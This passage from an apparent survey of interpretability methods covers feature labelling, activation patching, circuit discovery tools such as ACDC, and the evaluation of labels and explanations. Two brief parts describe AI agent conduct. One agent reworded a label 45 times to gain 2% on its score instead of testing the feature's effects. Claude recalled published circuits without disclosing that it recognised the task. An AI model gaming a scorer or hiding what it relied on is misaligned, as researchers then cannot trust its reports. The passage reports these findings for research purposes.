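Several existing measures do not depend on the labels, but they rank only dictionaries. Researchers can measure how well a dictionary rebuilds activations, how much the network's predictions worsen when it runs on the rebuilt activations, or how many features reappear when training is repeated with a new seed. Shuffling the labels would not change any of these results. Even if many features reappear, that does not rule out absorption, because the penalty that causes absorption is the same in every run.

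One measure tests both parts of a package, the dictionary and its labels. A scorer reads only the labels and predicts every feature's activation on new text. The network then runs on the predicted activations, and researchers measure how much worse it predicts the next token. Either a bad dictionary or bad labels would worsen its predictions, so the measure could rank packages by how much of the network's working they preserve. OpenAI tried this for single neurons in 2023. Paulo and Belrose report that an earlier attempt with whole sets of features gave mostly negative results. The measure is of little use for choosing between packages as long as they all do badly.

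Such a measure would also need to penalize long labels, as minimum description length would, and researchers would still have to choose how heavily to weigh length against the remaining errors.

Researchers cannot assume that reasonable measures will agree. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compared standard measures of interpretability for autoencoders trained on image models and found that they did not correlate with one another or with a label-based score that matched people's judgments of explanation quality. So although the mutual dependence of features and labels is not vicious in principle, there is not yet an agreed measure that would make selecting them jointly sound in practice.

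### Evidence from inside the network

Interpretability researchers can intervene on a network, which gives them a kind of evidence that linguists lacked. A corpus records what speakers said, and an informant can judge new sentences, but no linguist could switch off one rule in a speaker's head and see what changed. If two grammars predicted all the same judgments, the linguist had to choose between them on other grounds, such as simplicity. Interventions on a network can distinguish between explanations that fit the recorded activations equally well.

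Activations alone showed that the "starts with *s*" feature was inactive on *short*, but not whether the network still had that information. To find out, Chanin and colleagues set each active feature to zero in turn while the model was naming the word's first letter. Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. They then removed only the part of its direction that represents "starts with *s*", and the effect disappeared.

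In 2023, Huang and colleagues used interventions to test OpenAI's labels. For neurons labelled as responding to years, they gave GPT-2 XL the text "The year after 2023 is" but replaced the neurons' activations with those from "The year after 2000 is". If the neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001. They ran similar tests on numbers, verb tenses and the capitals of countries. On most tasks, neurons chosen by GPT-4's labels had about as much effect as random ones. Neurons chosen by how closely their activations followed the relevant words had much more effect, so some neurons did carry the information, but choosing by label had failed to find them. They found no neuron that could change the answer on its own.

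Newer results are better for features than for neurons, but still modest. Puri and colleagues strengthen or weaken a unit while the model writes, and a second model judges how often the labelled concept appears. If R₀ is the share of texts with the concept when the unit is off, and R is the highest share at any other setting, then

faithfulness = (R − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

or 0 if R is below R₀. A feature that raises the share from 5% to 20% scores 0.15 / 0.95, or about 0.16. That is roughly the average they found for sparse autoencoder features, compared with 0.01 for neurons. The comparison is not quite even, because they scaled the two kinds of unit differently. Labels based on the tokens that a feature promotes reached 0.29.

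Intervening on a single neuron may have no visible effect even when its label is right, because many other neurons may contribute to the same concept. The faithfulness measure also misses units that suppress a concept. Puri and colleagues did not check whether the altered text still made sense.

Researchers cannot always use interventions to determine which features are right, either. If two dictionaries cover the same region of activity with different directions, researchers can describe any change in that region using either dictionary. Changing one feature at a time may have simpler effects in one dictionary, which is a reason to prefer that dictionary. Researchers would then be choosing by simplicity, like Chomsky's linguists, but the simpler description would have to account for many more facts.

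## Automatic discovery and explanation of circuits

Even a correct label describes only one unit. To explain how a network carries out a task, researchers have to find the circuit responsible and then say what each of its components contributes. Since 2023, programs have automated much of the search for circuits. Researchers are now testing whether interpretability agents, language models that choose and run their own experiments, can explain the components.

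### Activation patching

Much of this research uses GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a block of neurons called an MLP. A component can receive the output of any component in an earlier layer, so the model has about 32,000 connections.

The best-known task is to complete sentences such as *When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to*. The right answer is *Mary*, the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues identified a circuit for this task by hand in 2022.

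The main tool is activation patching, an intervention that replaces a component's activation with the one it has on a different prompt. Huang and colleagues used it to test GPT-4's labels. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure as three runs of the model. The first run uses the original prompt. The second uses a corrupted prompt, in which the relevant information is missing or different, such as *When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to*. The third uses the original prompt again, but with one component's activation taken from the corrupted run.

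Suppose the model's score for *Mary* minus its score for *John* is 3 on the original prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. If patching one attention head lowers the difference from 3 to 1.5, that head accounts for

(3 − 1.5) / (3 − (−3)) = 0.25

or a quarter of the total change. Researchers can also patch in the other direction, putting an original activation into the corrupted run, and the two directions can disagree. If two heads do the same job and either one is enough, corrupting one of them changes nothing, but restoring one of them repairs the answer.

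The corrupted prompt largely determines what researchers find. In *MIB* (2025), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues point out that if the corrupted prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one rather than just producing it.

### How ACDC removes connections

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers had been finding circuits. They chose a behaviour, prompts that show it and a metric for it. They then decided how finely to divide the network, and patched repeatedly to remove the parts that the behaviour did not need. The paper's program, ACDC, automates only the patching.

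ACDC starts at the network's output and works back towards the input. At each component it takes the incoming connections one at a time, replaces the activation that passes along the connection with the corrupted one, and measures how far the predictions move from those of the full network. The measure is the KL divergence,

D = Σ p log(p / q)

where p is the probability the full network gives a token, q is the probability the reduced network gives it, and the sum covers all tokens. D is 0 if the predictions are identical. ACDC removes the connection for good if

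D after removal − D before removal < τ

where τ is a threshold that the researchers choose.

Suppose a network has three connections, A, B and C, and A and B do the same job. Removing either A or B alone raises D by 0.02, but removing the other one as well raises it by a further 0.28. Removing C always raises D by 0.08. If ACDC tests them in alphabetical order, the threshold changes the result:

| Connection | Increase in D | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.10 |
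|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | remove | remove |
| B | 0.28 | keep | keep |
| C | 0.08 | keep | remove |

ACDC keeps B and C at the lower threshold and only B at the higher one. The result also depends on the order of testing. If ACDC tests B before A, it keeps A and C at the lower threshold. In either order, the circuit leaves out a connection that could have replaced one it keeps.

This happens in real networks. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, ran ACDC repeatedly on the names task with a fixed threshold and changed only the order of the attention heads within each layer. The circuits averaged about 353 connections. Only 174 connections were in every circuit, while 608 were in at least one.

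ACDC has also reproduced published work. Given a prompt such as *The war lasted from 1517 to 15*, GPT-2 small completes the year with a number above 17. For this task ACDC kept 68 of the model's connections. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and they covered all five types of component in the published circuit. In the names task, however, ACDC tended to miss heads that lower the probability of the right name unless the threshold was very small. On two small networks with known circuits, it recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did badly with activations from corrupted prompts. Conmy and colleagues preferred corrupted prompts on most other tasks, so a researcher who did not already know the circuit might have chosen the wrong setting.

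### Faster methods and their scores

ACDC has to test connections one by one. A faster method, edge attribution patching, estimates the effect of every connection from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes how quickly the metric changes as each activation changes. This rate of change is the gradient. If a is the original activation and a′ the corrupted one, then

estimated effect = (a′ − a) × gradient

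With an original activation of 2, a corrupted activation of 0 and a gradient of 0.3, the estimate is −0.6. The formula assumes that the metric changes linearly between the two activations, so the estimate can be badly wrong when it doesn't. Some variants reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two activations. Other methods put an adjustable switch on every connection and train the switches to preserve the behaviour with as few connections as possible.

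Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Each graph covers a single prompt and uses features as nodes, instead of the attention heads and MLPs used in ACDC. The graph is built from a substitute model that replaces the MLPs with sparse features, so it also needs nodes for the parts of the MLP outputs that the features fail to reconstruct. Features are easier to label than whole heads, but any faults in the feature dictionary carry over to the graph. Mueller and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features were no better than plain neurons at isolating the concepts they tested.

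To compare methods for finding circuits, Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(network) − m(nothing))

where m is the difference in score between the right answer and the answer to the corrupted prompt, and "nothing" means that every component has its corrupted activation. If m is 3 for the network, −3 for nothing and 2.4 for the circuit, then f is 5.4 / 6, or 0.9. They compute f for circuits of different sizes and average the gap between f and 1 over the whole range, so a perfect method scores 0.

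*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports these scores on hidden test data. The last column is for a network trained to contain a known circuit. It gives the probability that a connection in the circuit ranks above one outside it, so higher is better and guessing gives about 0.5.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic, Llama | Hard science questions, Llama | Known circuit |
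|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Gradients averaged over inputs | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Gradients averaged over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

Scores this close to 0 suggest that the easier tasks are solved, but the average gives little weight to small circuits. A method would still score 0.03 if its circuits failed completely at every size up to 3% of the connections and were perfect at every larger size. In GPT-2 small, 3% is nearly 1,000 connections, too many for a person to understand as an explanation. On the known circuit, the same methods do much better than chance but still misrank many connections.

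Teams that entered the 2025 competition improved on some of these scores by combining several methods or by discarding connections whose estimated effect was positive on some samples and negative on others. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports a newer method that performs about as well as the gradient-based ones.

The competition also ranked methods by the average of f itself. On the names task in GPT-2 small, the best entry reached 2.43, compared with 1.85 for the best gradient-based method. A value above 1 means the circuit favors the right answer more strongly than the full network does. This happens because the circuit leaves out components that work against that answer, so it describes the network poorly even though it does the task well.

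### Many circuits for one behaviour

According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), no established method produces a unique or provably correct circuit for a real language model. One reason may be that many circuits explain the same behaviour equally well.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies a network small enough to search completely. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several programs can compute XOR through different intermediate steps. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1, checks whether only the second is 1, and returns 1 if either check succeeds.

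The researchers ran every possible circuit on its own, and 85 of them reproduced the full network's answers perfectly. They then looked for consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logical steps and found an average of 536 per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in total. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. At least in tiny networks, then, interventions can't always decide between explanations, which limits the hope described in the previous section.

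Many grammars can likewise fit one corpus, and Chomsky proposed choosing the simplest. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this would work for circuits, since it seems wrong to reject an entirely different explanation just because it has one more component. But Chomsky compared whole grammars, in which the rules for negation also had to work for questions, whereas an explanation of one behaviour does not have to account for any others. Méloux and colleagues also trained networks on one to four logical functions at once, and found fewer explanations for each function as the number of functions rose. This fits Chomsky's view that a wider range of facts narrows the choice, although the cause may instead be that the networks had less spare capacity.

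The exhaustive search also illustrates Chomsky's point about "practical" procedures. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections when researchers count a head's three kinds of input separately, and the number of possible subsets has 9,781 digits. ACDC and its successors are practical because they examine connections one at a time or use gradients, but they are not guaranteed to find the best circuit.

Large networks can also have more than one circuit for the same task. Chen and colleagues trained a search to find a circuit for the names task in GPT-2, then to find a second one with a penalty for overlapping the first. Each circuit got every answer right with all other connections set to zero. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96. Two random selections of those sizes would share about 46, so the circuits are nearly but not entirely unrelated. After 20 such searches, only 11 connections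 were in every circuit.

Starting from those 11, Chen and colleagues found a circuit of only three connections that was still right 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output. Wang and colleagues had found that this head lowers the probability of the names it attends to. None of the three connections controls where the head attends, so it may attend to all the words about equally and lower the probability of the repeated name once for each time it appears. That would usually leave the right name more probable, but Wang and colleagues thought the full network finds the answer in a different way. If this explanation is right, a circuit can do a task by itself without showing how the network normally does it.

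Chen and colleagues conclude that no single connection is essential. Removing any one of the three from the full network left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%, so the three are important together. The search also failed to find good circuits without them unless the researchers divided the task by the order of the names.

### Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

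Two circuits with few connections in common could still perform the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this on a copying task, in which a prompt contains a sequence such as A B C D and later repeats A B C, and the model has to produce D. They used common tokens in some prompts and rare ones in others, and extracted 75 circuits by running ACDC repeatedly on five Pythia models.

The circuits for common and rare tokens looked different, but so did circuits from repeated runs on the same kind of token. Connections that ACDC had found only for rare tokens also helped with common ones. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small networks to use two separate rules, which the tests distinguished.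 The researchers suggest keeping only the connections that appear in most runs.

How researchers test a circuit can hide such differences. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the method and got a less reassuring result. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document the general logic of high-risk systems, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would write compatible statements. The study ran 15,840 combinations of settings from published software on the names task in GPT-2 small, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The two most common conclusions contradicted each other. The circuit was large and mostly in the early layers in 41%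 of cases, and small and mostly in the late layers in 28%.

The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined connections. Differences in size explain part of this. About a third of the circuits had ten connections and more than a third had at least 5,000, so a small circuit entirely inside a large one would still have an overlap of 0.2% or less. But when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still placed the behaviour in different groups of layers (early, middle or late), against 38% for random circuits of the same sizes. Agreement between the circuits' behaviour was also barely above chance.

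The two studies are compatible. Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly repeated one method, which may keep finding versions of the same computation. Mahale also changed the metric and the kind of patching, and using a different metric can amount to asking a different question about the network. Harris's standard of explicit choices requires researchers to record the settings that produced a circuit.

A single task can also involve more than one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found circuits for variants of the same task and tested each on the other variants. Both circuits worked on both variants in only 43 of 136 pairs. Circuits for different tasks can overlap. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that removing a circuit of attention heads and MLPs hurt performance on other tasks as much as on its own. Circuits of individual neurons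 were more specific to a task, but few of the neurons recurred from one prompt to the next.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks use the same algorithm without first describing that algorithm. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates. They then made 100 network versions of each program, each of which was right at least 96% of the time.

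To compare two networks, they alter the parts outside each circuit and measure how closely the internal activations still resemble those of the other network. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between those four and the other two. The networks gave almost identical answers, but comparing their activations separated them by the kind of algorithm they used. The method cannot identify the algorithm itself, so someone still has to interpret at least one of the networks.

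### An agent that explains components

Once researchers have a circuit, they need to say what its parts do. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave this job to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1, a model that Anthropic released in 2025. They tested it on six circuits that people had already analysed:

| Task | Model | Components | Published groups |
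|---|---|---|---|
| Names | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Names | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Later years | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Last letter of an acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Colours of objects | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Contents of boxes | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The researchers told the agent which components were in the circuit and gave it 20 example prompts. For each component, the agent could see which earlier tokens a head attended to, which words the component's output would promote, and what happened after activation patching. It could also write new prompts. In each round it studied the latest results, proposed a few hypotheses and chose the next experiments. When it had settled on an explanation for every component, Claude grouped the components by function.

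The agent found that one head in the names task attended to the person who was not giving anything. It then tested whether the verb had to be about giving, with prompts such as *Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to*. It also reversed the order of the names and added a third person. It concluded that the head finds and promotes the name of the person who isn't acting, which is close to the published conclusion. But it also wrote that the head's preference for human names "makes evolutionary sense", a claim that none of its experiments could test.

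The agent analyzed every component three times and made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per analysis. Haklay and colleagues compared it with a simpler system in which Claude received a fixed set of results from the same tools and wrote an explanation in a single pass. GPT-5 then matched each explanation to one of the published descriptions for that circuit. Both systems often agreed with the published work, though rarely perfectly, and the agent was not consistently better than the simpler system.

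Newer models are considerably more capable than Claude Opus 4.1, so an agent built on one of them might gain more from running its own experiments. The test may also have been too easy to show an advantage. GPT-5 chose from two to seven descriptions, so a vague explanation could count as correct if it was closer to the right description than to the others. And the score depended only on the final explanation, so the agent got no credit for ruling out alternatives not considered in the single pass.

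### When the published answer is the test

Some of the published answers were doubtful. In the Pythia circuit, researchers had described one component as a "previous-token" head, which attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues ran the head on 150 passages of ordinary text, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. Anyone who applies such a label has to decide how many exceptions to allow, as Harris did when he sorted words into classes.

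The published analysis of the boxes task describes 40 heads as fetching the object in the right box. Haklay and colleagues checked these heads on 500 prompts. One head attended most to the right object in 90% of prompts and another in only 2%, and 28 of the 40 did so in less than half. However, replacing a head's activation with one from a different prompt seldom made the right answer more likely, which suggests that the heads were seldom working against that answer. The group probably does help to find the object, but the description does not fit every head.

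Claude could also give some of the answers from memory. When the researchers asked about the names circuit without providing any data, it listed most of the circuit's heads in GPT-2 small and what they do. GPT-5, which judged the explanations, could recall parts of the circuit too. The researchers could easily have missed Claude's prior knowledge, because it never mentioned recognizing the task during its analysis and its explanations mostly did not use the published terms. Its explanations still did not match the published ones perfectly.

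For the boxes task, Claude said it did not know of any published circuit, but given only one example sentence, it guessed an algorithm much like the published one. Such simple tasks have few likely mechanisms, and a well-informed model can often name them without experiments.

Haklay and colleagues tested whether Claude used the data at all by mixing randomly rearranged results into the real ones on the names task. Accuracy changed little until the noise made up about 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply for both systems, so memory alone cannot explain their success. The results at lower noise levels are harder to interpret, because Claude may have relied on memory or recognized the real pattern despite the noise.

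The researchers wanted to know whether the agent could explain circuits that nobody has analysed. A memorized explanation is no evidence that it can, even though, on Chomsky's view of justification, such an explanation can be just as true as a discovered one.

### Swapping components

Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads have the same function, swapping them should hardly affect the network. One part of a head's weights determines which tokens it attends to, and the other determines what it writes as a result. For every pair of heads in a circuit, the researchers swapped each part separately and measured how much the network's predictions changed on 40 prompts. They took the average of the two changes as the distance between the heads.

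They then scored each grouping by how close the heads in a group are to one another. If a is a head's average distance from the rest of its own group and b is its average distance from the nearest other group, the head's score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

A head with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5 scores 0.6. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. These are the averages over all heads, and for the two systems also over repeated runs:

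| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Names, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems did better than random grouping but worse than the published groupings on most tasks. Results varied widely between runs, and the best grouping of the acronym heads scored 0.30, well above the published one. On four of the five tasks, higher-scoring groupings tended to agree more with the published ones. Researchers could therefore run a system many times and keep the grouping with the best score, using the test as an evaluation procedure in Chomsky's sense.

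The test closely resembles Harris's substitution, with the 40 prompts as the frames and the network's predictions in place of a speaker's judgment. Like Harris's classes, the groups show which elements behave alike, but not what those elements do. Swapping the descriptions of two groups would not change any score in the table.

Swapping can also make heads that do different jobs look alike. In some of these circuits, other components can take over from a head, so swapping it with an unrelated head may barely change the predictions, and the distance between the two would be small.

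## Human decisions inside automated pipelines

The swapping test needs no published answer, but researchers still chose its 40 prompts and its formulas. Software that labels features involves many more such choices, few of which are visible in the finished label. Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling software, is a good example because its developers published the prompts, the settings and many of their tests.

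### From activations to a published label

Paulo and colleagues discuss a feature from layer 8 of Google's Gemma 2 9B. Before Delphi recorded any activations, people had chosen this model and layer, decided to study features instead of neurons, and set the dictionary size at 131,000 features.

Delphi then ran ten million tokens of text through the model and collected 32-token passages that activated the feature. When the explainer received only the passages with the strongest activations, it labelled the feature as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. When it received passages from the whole range of activations, its label covered both words for separation in space or time and colloquial words such as *buff* and *Buffy*. The broader label scored 0.93 on detection, and the narrower one scored 0.74.

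For another feature, sampling the whole range made the label worse. The strongest activations led to a label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89, while the wider sample led to a vague label about tokens near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. Strong and weak activations of the same feature often look different. Paulo and Belrose gave Llama 3.1 70B four passages with a feature's strongest activations and one with a weak activation of that feature. The model picked out the weak one 51% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

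Neither label for the layer 8 feature mentions that *buffer*, *buff* and *Buffy* begin with the same four letters. A distributional linguist would probably have noticed this first.

The prompt for Delphi's explainer includes instructions to keep the answer short, not to list possible interpretations and not to dwell on uninformative examples. It also contains a sample with the phrases *over the moon*, *till the cows come home* and *than meets the eye*. The sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment", so someone had to decide to include sentiment in the label.

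The detection prompt has a stranger sample, whose label is about positions in American football, "specifically the tight end position". The sample answers accept a passage about a tackle and a guard but reject one about a defensive end, although none of these is a tight end. The rejection may be left over from the fuzzing prompt, where the same passage is wrong because the words *to the* are also marked. The detection instructions mention mislabelled tokens too, although detection passages have no marks. Paulo and colleagues tested several changes to the explainer's prompt but report no test of different sample answers.

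A label can then appear on Neuronpedia with its score. According to the website's description of fuzzing, inactive passages have random tokens marked in the same proportion as active ones. In the stored runs that Chen examined, however, inactive passages had nearly twice as many marks on average.

Knowing that a label came from Delphi is not enough to identify these choices, because the software has changed. According to EleutherAI's documentation, the default text is now a collection prepared for a different model, SmolLM2. Users can replace the random inactive passages with ones that resemble the active passages in meaning, and can show both kinds to the explainer.

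Finally, someone has to decide what counts as a good label. Paulo and colleagues want one that separates active from inactive passages. Parkhamchuk and Payne set five criteria in *Automating Interpretability with Agents*: a label should cover most of the feature's activations, be brief, allow for edge cases, have a clear scope, and state any clear effect the feature has on the model's output.

The table lists the decisions behind the two-part label. Unless otherwise noted, the numbers are median detection scores over a larger set of features. They can be compared with 0.74, the score under the settings in the second column.

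| Decision | Setting | Measured effect of other choices | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of unit | autoencoder feature | 0.59 with the most active neurons | Paulo and colleagues |
| Dictionary size | 131,000 | 0.70 with 16,000 | Paulo and colleagues |
| Corpus | ten million tokens, mostly from the web | 0.76 on the Pile, but large changes for single features | Paulo and colleagues; van der Ben and colleagues |
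| Passage length | 32 tokens | no significant change | Paulo and colleagues |
| Number of examples | 40 | 0.71 with 10, 0.73 with 60 | Paulo and colleagues |
| Choice of examples | whole range of activations | 0.72 with the strongest only | Paulo and colleagues |
| Prompt | gives activation strengths | 0.73 without them | Paulo and colleagues |
| Sample answers | idioms, football positions | none reported | |
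| Explainer | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.70 with Llama 3.1 8B, 0.75 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Paulo and colleagues |
| Scorer | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.70 with Llama 3.1 8B, 0.72 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Paulo and colleagues |
| Score | detection and fuzzing | rank correlation of detection with fuzzing 0.73, with simulation 0.44 | Paulo and colleagues |
| Threshold | left to the user | a cut-off of 0.35 on average scores passed 58% of features with no clear pattern | Kim and colleagues |
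| Standard for a good label | separates active from inactive passages | 19 of 50 labels failed five other criteria | Parkhamchuk and Payne |

Apart from the type of unit, most of these decisions change the median by only a few hundredths. But single labels can change a lot while the median stays steady, as the buffer and food examples show. Different scoring methods can also give the same label very different scores. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature labelled as web addresses with query parameters that scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing scorer only had to recognize marked web addresses, while the simulation scorer had to predict which parts of an address activate the feature.

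### One model as informant and analyst

Harris's informant judged whether two utterances were the same, and the linguist worked out the system behind those judgments. An explainer has to do both jobs at once, detecting that a set of passages is alike and suggesting what they have in common.

A language model can do this because it learned from human writing and because developers usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers. Its judgments of similarity therefore come from a great many people, and researchers can't ask them about a particular label, whereas Harris's linguist could ask the informant again or find a second speaker. An explainer also judges similarity as people tend to, but the network under study may group passages differently.

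In Paulo and Belrose's test, an evaluator sees five passages and picks the one that does not activate a feature. This separates the informant's job from the analyst's, because the evaluator judges the passages but never has to explain the judgment. Paulo and Belrose count a feature as interpretable if a person can do this, even if nobody can put the pattern into words. People succeeded 78% of the time when the other four passages had the strongest activations, and less often when the activations were weaker.

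### Judgment in the explainer and in the scorer

Chomsky argued that the origin of a hypothesis is irrelevant to its truth. If so, then for the explainer alone, human judgment is mostly harmless. Llama may suggest buffers because people write about buffers more often than about words beginning with *buff*, but the label still has to predict new passages. However, the explainer's biases can keep it from proposing a better label. If it never suggests spelling patterns, testing will not show that one would have fitted.

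The argument does not extend to the scorer, whose judgments are part of the test. OpenAI acknowledged this in 2023 by adding "according to GPT-4" to its description of the highest-scoring labels. If a scorer misreads a good label, the label fails, and no later step corrects the mistake.

Parkhamchuk and Payne's results suggest that this happens. Of the 19 Delphi labels that failed their criteria, seven had the wrong breadth, seven described the input of features better explained by their output, two were false and three were hard to read. One of the unreadable labels took 89 words to list days and times. Interpretability researchers then wrote labels to meet the criteria, after trying out prompts and strengthening features to see the effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the labels for 27 features, including some from an agent that could run its own experiments:

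| Source of the labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |

The embedding score uses a small model to turn the label and each passage into lists of numbers, then measures whether active passages lie closer to the label than inactive ones do. It does not rely on a language model's judgment. The experts' labels did almost as well as Delphi's on this score but much worse on detection, so how good they look depends largely on the choice of score.

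For one feature, Delphi's label was just *so far*, and it scored 97.5% on detection. An expert's label added *thus far* and the *to* of *to date*, and scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the scorer has trouble applying such qualifications. They also see weak evidence that the features limit the scores, since many have no clean description. The experts may also have been wrong about some features. People's labels do not always score badly, though. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, one person's labels scored as well as Llama's. Unlike that person, Parkhamchuk and Payne's experts were writing to meet criteria that do not count toward a detection score.

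The kinds of labels a scorer rates highly can also affect which labels an explainer proposes. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent could test what a feature does to the output, but it seldom did, because the results did not raise its scores. In one run it reworded a label 45 times seeking a 2% gain. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the label with the highest score outperformed both Delphi and the agent. Chomsky's argument assumes that a test is independent of the guess, but when developers tune an explainer to a score, the judgments behind the score also influence the guesses.

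### How well people and models agree

Researchers usually defend a model scorer by showing that it agrees with people. Paulo and Belrose call human evaluation the gold standard and accept a model's judgments only to the extent that they match it. It therefore matters how well people agree with one another.

The share of matching answers can mislead, because two people who both nearly always answer "yes" will agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

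κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is the share of cases on which they agree and c is the share expected by chance. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two people judged whether interpretations of 40 features were plausible and agreed on 92.5% of them. The reported kappa of 0.83 implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 57%. They agreed less about how the parts of each interpretation were related, with 70% agreement and a kappa of 0.58. An automated score matched their decisions about plausibility on 38 and 37 of the 40 features.

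For circuits, too, agreement between people and model judges depends on what they are judging. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports kappas of 0.75 and 0.86 on two measures of finished explanations. Kappa was only 0.48 on whether an agent's plan for testing its explanation was sound, and people also agreed less with each other on that question. In Chomsky's argument, everything depends on the choice of test, which these judges assessed least reliably.

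In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated GPT-5-mini's task of predicting activations for 30 features. Their answers matched the model's 97.3% of the time, but the resulting scores correlated at only 0.74. This could happen if most passages did not activate the feature and were easy to recognize as such, while the disagreements fell on the few passages that largely determine a score.

Paulo and Belrose compared two people's scores on 40 features and found a correlation of 0.87. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had correlations of 0.86 and 0.69 with those of the two people. In a larger comparison, the stronger models mostly agreed more with one another than with people. This might mean that the models share tendencies that people lack, but people had judged only 10 to 20 sets of passages per feature, compared with 100 for the models, which made their scores noisier and would also lower the correlation.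 *RouterInterp* (2026), a study of how some models route tokens to specialized parts, found no significant difference between human–human and human–model agreement, though with only two people per example it could easily have missed one.

People also make simple mistakes. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) paid online workers to say whether pictures showed clear concepts such as lizards, and about 13% of the answers were wrong. That error rate is a serious problem for rare concepts. If 10 of 1,000 pictures show a lizard, a worker would correctly mark about 9 and wrongly mark about 129 others.

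Asking several workers helps. If 1% of pictures show a lizard and three workers all say yes, the probability that there is one rises to

0.87³ × 0.01 / (0.87³ × 0.01 + 0.13³ × 0.99) ≈ 0.75

This assumes that the workers make mistakes independently. If all three mistake the same kind of newt for a lizard, their agreement is much weaker evidence. To save money, the researchers also used an image model to choose which pictures to show and to supply the starting probability, so their human evaluation relied partly on the model's output.

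Human judges do not fix a badly chosen test. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, perhaps the most common human evaluation shows people the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and asks whether the label fits. The label "animal" would pass this test even if the neuron responded only to pets. Agreement with experts does not prove that a label is right either, since some published descriptions of circuit components have turned out to be doubtful.

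### DECODE

Kim and colleagues built DECODE to put experts back into the process. The system uses agreement among three explainers as a proxy for truth, much as social scientists compare the work of several people who code the same interviews. It splits the labels into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. Each explainer's phrases share a total weight of 1. If n explainers contributed to a group and the phrases in it have a total weight of w, the group's score is

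S = w × (n − 1) / 2

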